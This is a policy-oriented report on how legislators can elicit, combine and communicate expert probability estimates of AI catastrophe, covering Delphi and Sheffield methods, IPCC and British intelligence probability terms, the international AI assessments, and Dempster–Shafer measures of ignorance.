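When experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, for example for the year in which AI will surpass humans at most work, averaging the low ends and the high ends separately is a poor way to combine them. Colson and Cooke report that this method produced significantly overconfident or otherwise inaccurate ranges in 18 of the 33 studies they examined. If one expert gives 2028 to 2032 and another gives 2060 to 2100, the combined range is 2044 to 2066, which excludes every year in the first expert's range. A linear pool of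 the two experts' distributions would keep both periods.

### Combining estimates through discussion

A formula uses only the numbers, while discussion can also reveal that two experts were answering different questions, or that one expert knows something the others don't. The three best-known procedures all start with private estimates, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the others, but they differ in what happens next.

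In the Delphi method, experts usually don't meet. They exchange estimates and reasons anonymously, then revise them. The 272-expert study of AI risks used this method over three rounds. Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for using it: anonymity reduces the influence of status, and feedback removes disagreements that came only from a misread definition or a hasty answer, leaving the real ones.

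The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a group discussion. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names and leads a discussion of the evidence and the reasons for the differences. The experts don't have to agree. They each make a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, usually the mean.

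The Sheffield method does aim for agreement. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. The facilitator trains the experts in probability and has them practise on an unrelated question.
2. The experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are using.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes is meant to prevent experts from fixing on a best guess and giving too narrow a range around it.
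4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows the curves to the group and asks about the differences.
5. The group agrees on one distribution, the facilitator explains what it implies, and the group revises it if necessary.

At the fifth step, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% might never accept 5% personally but could agree that such an observer would settle on 5%.

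Williams and colleagues compared the Sheffield method with the classical model and equal weighting, using experts helping to plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield method did best. However, they tested only one panel, on medical questions with known answers.

Discussion also affects which formula to use afterwards. Dietrich and List note that once experts have exchanged their evidence, their opinions rest on shared information. This strengthens the case for the logarithmic pool and removes most of the reason to extremize.

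The danger is that experts may move toward the group without learning anything. Suppose the organiser shows our five experts the median of 5%, and each moves halfway toward it on the logarithmic scale of odds because they are uncomfortable being far from everyone else. Their estimates become 0.7%, 2.3%, 5%, 10.3% and 18.7%. The highest estimate is now about 26 times the lowest, down from 500 times, and the mean has fallen from 15.2% to 7.4%. No one has produced new evidence, but the panel would seem to the committee to be converging on the truth.

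Anonymity only partly protects against pressure to conform, because experts can still see the majority view even if they can't see who holds it. A committee can ask for the estimates from every round and the reason for each change. "I had overlooked the deadline" and "another expert described a test I didn't know about" are good reasons to change an estimate. If most experts moved toward the middle without giving a reason, the first-round estimates are probably a better record of what the panel believes.

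### When to report more than one figure

Some disagreements persist after long discussion. In the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, one group's median was 20% and the other's was 0.12% after eight weeks of argument. The mean of those two figures is 10.1%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. Few people in either group would have defended either number. Williams and colleagues describe the same problem when experts give ranges. If the ranges barely overlap, the logarithmic pool can put most of the probability on values between them that no expert considers likely. Williams and colleagues accept that a panel with two prevailing hypotheses may prefer to produce two distributions.

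A legislature should get separate figures when the estimates form clusters, when those clusters reflect different views of how the world works, or when another reasonable rule for combining them would change the conclusion. The five-expert example meets the last condition, because a member might well vote differently at 15% than at 4%. The AI Impacts survey also meets it, because its median was 5% and its mean was 16.2%.

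In such cases, the most useful summary is the full list of estimates, in order, with each expert's main reason beside it. Members can then see, without relying on any formula, that four of the five experts put the risk at 1% or more and two put it at 20% or more. They can also see how few experts gave the most alarming and the most reassuring figures. If the staff add a pooled figure, they should name the rule they used to combine the estimates, explain why it suits the experts' evidence, and report how much the result changes when they leave out the highest or lowest estimate.

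With hundreds of respondents, a chart has to replace the list. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, answers of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% all sit near the left edge, so the sceptics appear to agree with one another. An axis that spaces 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally shows that their answers can differ by a factor of a hundred.

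## The IPCC's calibrated language and what it would do for AI risk

Legislators usually see an estimate as a phrase in a summary, and a phrase like Christiano's "meaningful risk" can leave the probability very unclear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, avoids this by defining its terms, so that "very likely" in its reports means a probability of at least 90%. The IPCC calls this calibrated language, which refers only to the agreed meanings and doesn't show that events rated very likely happen nine times out of ten.

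### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors have two scales. One is for likelihood, the probability of an event or result. (An asterisk marks extra terms that authors may also use.)

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
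| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges have imprecise boundaries and overlap, so a 5% event is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A likelihood term can rest on statistics, models or expert judgement. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When authors know enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a range such as 90–95% without the likelihood term.

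The other scale rates confidence, or how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, but no formula determines it. "High confidence" does not mean 80% or any other probability.

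What authors may publish depends on how much they know:

| What the authors know | What they may publish |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand its causes poorly or can't measure them | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the ratings |
| The order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the ratings |
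| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood term or number, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

The rule for single events is the important one for AI, because extinction would be a single event. Mastrandrea and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about it, because they also say that authors can omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, which implies that some published probabilities will have a lower one.

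### How one finding changed

The IPCC's statements about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation show how the rules work for a rare and severe outcome. This system of currents carries warm water north, and its collapse would disrupt weather across several continents. In the simulations used for the 2007 report, the circulation weakened by about a quarter on average by 2100, and it did not shut down abruptly in any of them. The models could still be missing something, so the IPCC did not rule out a collapse. It called a "large abrupt transition" this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability below 10%.

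The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans still called a collapse of the Atlantic current "very unlikely", but added "medium confidence". Its 2021 report gave no probability and stated medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. The scientists had become less sure of the models, which may make the current too stable and mostly leave out meltwater from Greenland. Readers who compare the two reports can see that the scientists trusted their evidence less, but can't tell whether they thought a collapse had become more probable.

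Author teams settle on such wording through discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors can rely too heavily on figures from earlier reports. They suggest that each member write down a judgement before the discussion, and recommend formal elicitation where it suits the question. The team must publish a "traceable account" in the chapter, describing the evidence, the level of agreement and the assumptions behind the finding.

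Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that after the fifth assessment, critics complained that IPCC authors had used the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between likelihood, confidence and the ratings of evidence and agreement remained unclear. The ocean-current finding is a good example of the inconsistency, since it used likelihood, then both scales, then only confidence. Aven and Renn make a deeper criticism in *An Evaluation of the treatment of risk and uncertainties*, that the IPCC's treatment of risk lacks a convincing conceptual foundation. Some of the looseness is deliberate, because the same rules have to serve physicists, ecologists and economists.

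The scheme may also push authors towards caution. If they can give a number only when their confidence is high, they will leave out numbers for the outcomes that scientists understand least, which may include the worst ones. Working by consensus and needing government approval for the summaries add to this pressure. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly guard against it by encouraging authors to report on the tails, the extreme ends of the range of possible outcomes, with numbers where possible and in words where not. They do so because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large, lasting, widespread or irreversible.

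Janzwood points out that the IPCC has not updated the framework since 2010, despite the criticism. The IPCC says that governments agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment's three main reports in February 2025. A committee that wants to copy the scheme should check whether those reports will use a newer version.

### What readers think the words mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report, including the one about the Atlantic current, and gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table. A third group saw the IPCC's range printed beside each term, and a fourth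 saw a narrower range.

| Term | IPCC range | Median answer, no printed range | Median answer, printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the ranges reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%, but the median answer for "very unlikely" was still well above the 10% limit.

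The results hold in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In all 25 samples, readers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found that printing the numerical ranges raised the share of answers within the IPCC's limits from 27% to 40%. Participants who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did, which would matter for any international assessment of AI.

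Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, mostly Australians, using sentences from US intelligence reports. The ranges participants gave overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32% among those who saw only the words, 39% among those who could click through to a table, and 66% among those who saw the numbers in brackets. The US scale's categories don't overlap, which may be one reason its readers did better than the IPCC's.

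Changing the definitions to match ordinary usage would also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what the terms meant to them and drew new boundaries from the answers. By one method, "very unlikely" became 0–15% and "very likely" became 65–100%. Among British and Australian answers, 41% to 50% fell within new boundaries drawn this way, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own. But authors using the new scale could no longer use "very likely" to separate a 70% chance from a 99% chance.

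IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who led a chapter on risk and uncertainty and thought the IPCC "would do well to consider the study carefully". N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change, saying that representatives of 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. This is a weak defence, because people who misread a term usually don't know it and so have no reason to object. A better defence would be that the experiments tested members of the public, and officials who use the reports in their work may do better.

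### The British intelligence yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a similar scheme, which some legislators will already know from security briefings. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes this scheme, a probability yardstick with seven terms. The table compares the yardstick with the IPCC's scale, the US intelligence scale and the American usage that Ho and colleagues measured.

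| Term | IPCC | British yardstick (approximate) | US intelligence | Ordinary American usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 0–1% | up to 5% | 1–5% | – |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | 10–20% | 5–20% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25–35% | 20–45% | 15–45% |
| Realistic possibility | – | 40% to just under 50% | – | – |
| Even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 33–66% | – | 45–55% | – |
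| Likely | 66–100% | 55–75% | 55–80% | 45–65% |
| Very or highly likely | 90–100% | 80–90% | 80–95% | 65–100% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 99–100% | 95% to just under 100% | 95–99% | – |

The same words can mean different things on these scales. A 70% chance is "likely" on all three official scales, but a 15% chance is "unlikely" to the IPCC and "highly unlikely" to a British analyst. The British ranges don't overlap, but they leave gaps, so an analyst who puts an event at 7% has to round up to "highly unlikely" or down to "remote chance".

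British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on their sources, how rigorously they analysed those sources, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This is more useful than the IPCC's one-word level, because a legislature could act on it by funding the missing research.

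The UK Government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. Gold objects to AI estimates on similar grounds. But from 2004 to 2011 a Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the unit's head reported that analysts resisted the numbers at first but got used to them, and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

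### A "very unlikely" extinction

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, which is "unlikely" in the IPCC's terms. Exactly 10% is on the border with "very unlikely", and a British analyst would call it "highly unlikely". These phrases make the risk easy to dismiss, although no regulator would license a reactor with a 10% chance of melting down. "Unlikely" describes only the probability, and the reason to worry about a 10% risk of extinction is how much would be lost.

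The experimental evidence on this objection is mixed. The median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, so the phrase might make people overestimate the risk. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that severity may also affect how readers interpret it, and none of these experiments used a sentence about human extinction. But negative wording draws attention to the event not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same probability. A reader could therefore overestimate the probability of a "very unlikely" extinction and still feel reassured.

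Printing the numerical probability is safest. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both sides of a probability, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. "Humanity will very likely survive AI" and "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" can express the same estimate, so a summary that gives only one of them influences how readers react to it.

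If authors followed the IPCC's rules strictly, however, they would probably not give a probability of extinction at all. The evidence is mostly theory and laboratory tests, which most authors would call limited. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters both showed low agreement. In that case the rules allow only ratings of evidence and agreement, so the finding would read "AI could cause human extinction this century (limited evidence, low agreement)". This is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if every expert's estimate were a hundred times lower. Irving's 50% would also be left out. "About as likely as not" seems to fit it, but he uses the figure to show that basic questions remain open, and the IPCC forbids using the term that way.

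Authors can avoid this problem by reporting the estimates as facts about the experts. Anyone who checks the tournament's records can have high confidence that the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 3%, though nobody can have high confidence that the probability is 3%. The wording has to make clear which claim the authors are making.

Some authors would give a probability anyway and label it "low confidence", as British analysts can. Low confidence means the estimate could be wrong in either direction, though a legislator may take it as permission to ignore the estimate. If experts have low confidence that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", the true risk may be well above 10%, which is more worrying than the same finding with high confidence. Neither scale shows how much the figure might change, so some researchers have proposed numerical measures of ignorance.

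### A finer scale for rare disasters

The IPCC's lowest term covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, and many estimates of AI risk fall within that range. The table sorts some of the earlier estimates into narrower bands. These estimates concern different events and dates, so the table compares only the term each would receive.

| Probability | IPCC term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 | Unlikely | 20%: "concerned" group, 2023 study, existential catastrophe by 2100 |
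| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Very unlikely | 3%: AI experts, 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.38%: superforecasters, same question |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.08%: LEAP experts, a tenth of humanity killed, by 2030 with slow progress |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.0001%: superforecasters, extinction by 2030 |

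The IPCC scale assigns the same term to the last two superforecaster figures, although they differ by a factor of 3,800. As probabilities of extinction, with a world population of about 8.2 billion, they imply roughly 31 million and 8,200 expected deaths.

Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, perhaps 0 to 1%, in fields that deal with rare events. The IPCC has already done this, but AI would need still finer divisions. Inventing more words probably won't help, because readers may struggle to remember more than seven terms. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can distinguish nine to twelve numerical categories, while people asked to describe probabilities in words produce only five or six. For rare disasters, then, a numerical range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is better than adding another adverb to "unlikely".

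The bands are only as reliable as the estimates in them. Karger admits that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, a problem that especially affects the lower bands. An expert who can't tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000 should give a range that covers several bands.

The IPCC's advice on extreme outcomes and conditional claims would help even if authors gave no probability. They could describe the worst outcomes they consider possible, how they might come about, and whether anyone could reverse them. For a conditional claim like Christiano's, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging certainty about the cause and the effect separately. Authors might be fairly sure that people would lose control of a badly aligned superintelligence but very unsure whether anyone will build one, and a single "low confidence" label would hide the first judgement.

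### The two international assessments of AI

AI now has two international assessments loosely comparable to the IPCC's. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs one and co-chairs the other. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its executive summary uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without giving them numerical ranges.

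Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from a standstill to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. All four are "plausible", but none has a probability. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain particular abilities, and they advise governments to plan for several scenarios. That is sensible for a ministry drawing up contingency plans, but without probabilities for the scenarios, a legislature can't combine LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk.

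Bengio and colleagues do give numbers for measurable things, such as a median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also separate risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those that rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Like a confidence scale, this gives readers some indication of how strong the evidence is, but without standard levels they can't easily compare one finding with another. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios "vary widely", which an IPCC author would call low agreement.

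The other assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), comes from a panel of 40 scientists and experts that the General Assembly established in 2025. It represents a "broad consensus", which does not commit any member to every point. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary gives no probability or confidence level for this and doesn't define "catastrophic".

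British intelligence analysts could not write that sentence under their own rules, which warn against saying that something "might happen" because the phrase implies a judgement without making clear what it is. Almost everyone in the AI debate could agree with the sentence, including a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). With the evidence already available, the panel could write something more informative: "In a 2022 study, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters (limited evidence, low agreement)."

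## Stating ignorance separately from probability

A legislator who sees a "low confidence" label knows to be wary of a figure but not how much evidence supports it. In May 2026 Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed using numbers instead. He would still ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Ignorance is the share that neither answer accounts for.

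The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of Arthur Dempster's work on statistical inference and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. In ordinary probability theory, a person must divide all the weight among individual outcomes. Dempster–Shafer theory also lets them put weight on "one of these, but I can't tell which" (Denœux, 2018, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*).

### A die with three hidden faces

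Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Each of the three hidden faces could be either.

| Measure | Chance of a star | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three visible faces has a star |
| Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have no star |

Belief is the weight of evidence for an event. Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Neither requires a guess about the hidden faces, but estimating the probability does. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would say 1/3, while someone who gives each hidden face an even chance of having a star would say 5/12.

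Lohn writes an expert's position as a confidence triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is the evidence for catastrophe, *N* is the evidence for no catastrophe, and *I* is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is *C*, and the plausibility of catastrophe is *C* + *I*. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

### What 25% can mean

The concerned group in the 2023 study initially gave a median probability of 25% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Lohn points out that an expert who says 25% could hold either of two very different positions.

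An expert who reports [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and attributes the remaining uncertainty to chance. Belief and plausibility are both 25%. A legislator who accepts this report should expect little from further research and should treat the risk as a known one-in-four chance.

With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is favours safety by three to one. Belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. The legislator learns from this that nearly everything is still unknown and that one good study could change the estimate a lot. Lohn adds that some experts may say "25% probability" when they mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which represents some evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

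Two groups could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. A sceptic at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1%, and a worried expert at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25%. They would disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much they don't know. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but he thinks the real groups probably did differ in belief, since they started from different historical precedents.

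Lohn gets these probabilities by dividing *C* by *C* + *N*, which leaves ignorance out. The formula fails when there is no evidence against catastrophe, because even [0.001, 0, 0.999] becomes 100%. Denœux describes another conversion, by Philippe Smets, which divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. It turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50% instead of 25%. If the committee lists catastrophe by misuse and by loss of control as separate outcomes, their combined probability rises to about 66%. A committee should therefore ask for the probability directly, as Lohn recommends, rather than calculate it from the triplet.

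### Combining experts at 15% and 20%

Suppose expert A says 15% and expert B says 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

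The analyst then has to decide what to do with the 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, consider Yager's rule more honest because it leaves the conflict visible.

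Now suppose that everything the experts didn't assign to catastrophe is ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The two experts don't contradict each other. Where one has evidence and the other is ignorant, the evidence still counts toward catastrophe, so both rules give a combined belief of 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Lohn also works through a case in between, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the first pair of triplets by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which makes A's triplet [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

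| The other 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, from experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The choice of rule barely changes the combined belief in catastrophe here. The analyst's assumption about the remaining 85% and 80% changes it about eightfold under Dempster's rule and elevenfold under Yager's. If the analyst treats the remainders as evidence of safety, both experts are giving strong evidence against catastrophe, and combining it pushes the result below either expert's figure. If the analyst treats them as ignorance, both experts are giving modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the result is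 higher than either figure. An expert who says only "15%" hasn't told the analyst which assumption to use.

### What independence means

Both rules multiply the experts' numbers, which makes sense only if their evidence is independent. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, notes that critics have often found it hard to know when evidence is independent, or even what "independent" means here. Shafer answered with an analogy to coded messages. A sender picks a code at random and uses it to encode a true statement. The receiver knows how likely each code was but not which one the sender picked, so he decodes the message with each possible code. Two pieces of evidence are independent if they are like messages from senders who picked their codes separately. Wilson concedes that it will often be very hard to say whether real evidence fits this description.

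For witnesses, independence roughly means that whatever might make one of them wrong has no bearing on whether another is wrong. Experts who rely on the same articles about AI aren't independent, and the error from treating them as if they were grows with each expert added. Suppose ten experts all say 15%, and the committee's only evidence is one paper they have all read. If the other 85% is ignorance, either rule raises the belief to 80%. If it is evidence of safety, Dempster's rule lowers the belief to about 1 in 34 million. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends the logarithmic pool instead, which would leave the estimate at 15%.

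### Intervals and sets of probabilities

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give a range of probabilities. The die has between one and four stars, so the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, the same numbers as belief and plausibility. For the two experts, the range is 15% to 20%. Both 0.042 and 0.32 fall outside it, because the range only spans the experts' estimates and doesn't combine them as separate pieces of evidence.

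Kyburg, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, showed that sets of probabilities can represent everything Shafer's belief functions can. They can also represent the range of 2% to 10% that a committee can infer from LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows that no belief function can represent this kind of knowledge. The usual workaround treats each forecast as a separate if-then rule and ends up multiplying them, which here would give a belief of 0.2%, lower than the risk in either scenario.

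An interval is often enough for a decision. For example, a measure that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe pays for itself, on average, if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Every probability between 15% and 20% is above that threshold, so the committee needn't choose one.

If the interval is 0.1% to 50%, the expected loss without the measure is between $1 billion and $500 billion, and the answer depends on the decision rule. Denœux reviews several:

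- Maximin compares the worst cases. The measure wins, because $10 billion is less than $500 billion.
- Maximax compares the best cases. The measure loses, because $10 billion is more than $1 billion.
- The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The measure wins if the worst case gets at least 2% of the weight.
- Minimax regret looks for the choice with the smallest possible mistake. Adopting the measure could waste $9 billion and rejecting it could cost $490 billion, so the measure wins.

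Each rule has a weakness. Under maximin, a single witness who says 99% can determine the outcome. Under minimax regret, adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two, so an amendment that nobody would vote for could change which of two bills looks better. Other methods leave the options unranked when the information is too poor. Strat (2013) writes in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* that without enough information "no theory can prescribe actions without making additional assumptions". One of those assumptions is how cautious to be, which is a question for elected members more than for AI experts.

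### Objections to belief and plausibility

The best-known objection is a paradox by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which the doctors disagree, which leaves only the tumour, so the combined belief in a tumour is 100% even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Similarly, if one expert gave 99% to AI-driven prosperity, another gave 99% to stagnation, and each gave 1% to extinction, the rule would put the combined belief in extinction at 100%.

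The paradox arises mostly because each doctor assigns zero to the other's diagnosis. If each assigned it 1% instead, the combined belief in a tumour would fall to about 0.5%. If each doctor really had ruled out the other's diagnosis, a tumour would be the right answer. Yager's rule avoids the paradox by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which is safe but gives the patient almost no information.

*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) goes further and argues that some evidence can't be combined at all. If a table lists 100 possible futures, and Expert A marks 15 of them as catastrophes while Expert B marks 20, the two must disagree on at least five. By this test, nobody should combine the two experts' estimates when neither expert admits ignorance, and the figures of 0.042 and 0.03 are meaningless. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer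 Theory* (Yen, 2013) replies that the problem comes from Zadeh's way of modelling the theory and disappears in another model.

Pearl's criticism is that belief measures what he calls a probability of provability, meaning the chance that the evidence is enough to prove a claim. A legislator usually wants the chance that the claim is true. In Pearl's example, Mary's sandwich is either ham or turkey. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his belief in winning is zero, since neither result of the toss would prove that he has won. Learning what is in the sandwich would raise his belief to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to find out, though the answer can't change the chance of winning, and a committee could waste money on research in the same way.

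Pearl also shows that Dempster's rule can remove ignorance from a result even when nobody has learned the missing information, which is a serious fault in a method meant to keep ignorance visible. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with equal probability, and a jailer truthfully says that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, but Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, with no ignorance left.

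Pearl prefers to update on evidence using likelihood ratios, which show how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. He translates support of 15%, with the rest ignorance, into a ratio of 1/0.85. Multiplying the ratios for experts A and B gives 1/0.85 × 1/0.80, or about 1.47. Someone who started at 1% would move to about 1.5%, and someone who started at 10% would move to 14%. Both figures are far less alarming than the belief of 0.32 derived from the same statements. Pearl does praise belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, and Lohn quotes him on this.

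Lohn accepts several of the objections. He calls it an important shortcoming that different rules can give strange and varied results, and he says policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' views on the strength of the evidence as they are of experts' probabilities. He also concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He thinks they could be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. But he makes the proposal mainly to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy.

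Even with practice, experts would be hard to test. A forecaster who gives 10% to a hundred events can be graded with a Brier score, but a witness who answers [0, 0, 1] every time is never wrong. Lohn proposes no score that would distinguish honest ignorance from evasion. Wide intervals have the same problem.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it with evidence, would say that one probability is enough to make a choice. Denœux cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued that a rational person always acts as if maximising expected value under a single set of probabilities. In the example of the $10 billion measure, a member who uses the Hurwicz rule and weights the two ends of the interval equally acts like someone whose probability is 25%, so the interval only hides that number. Smets, who supported belief functions, also thought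 people should convert them to probabilities before acting, because otherwise an opponent could offer them a series of bets that was sure to lose them money overall.

Critics question Savage's assumptions, and Daniel Ellsberg's experiments showed that people tend to break one of them when they don't know the odds. The experiments are evidence of how people choose, so they don't settle how a legislature should.

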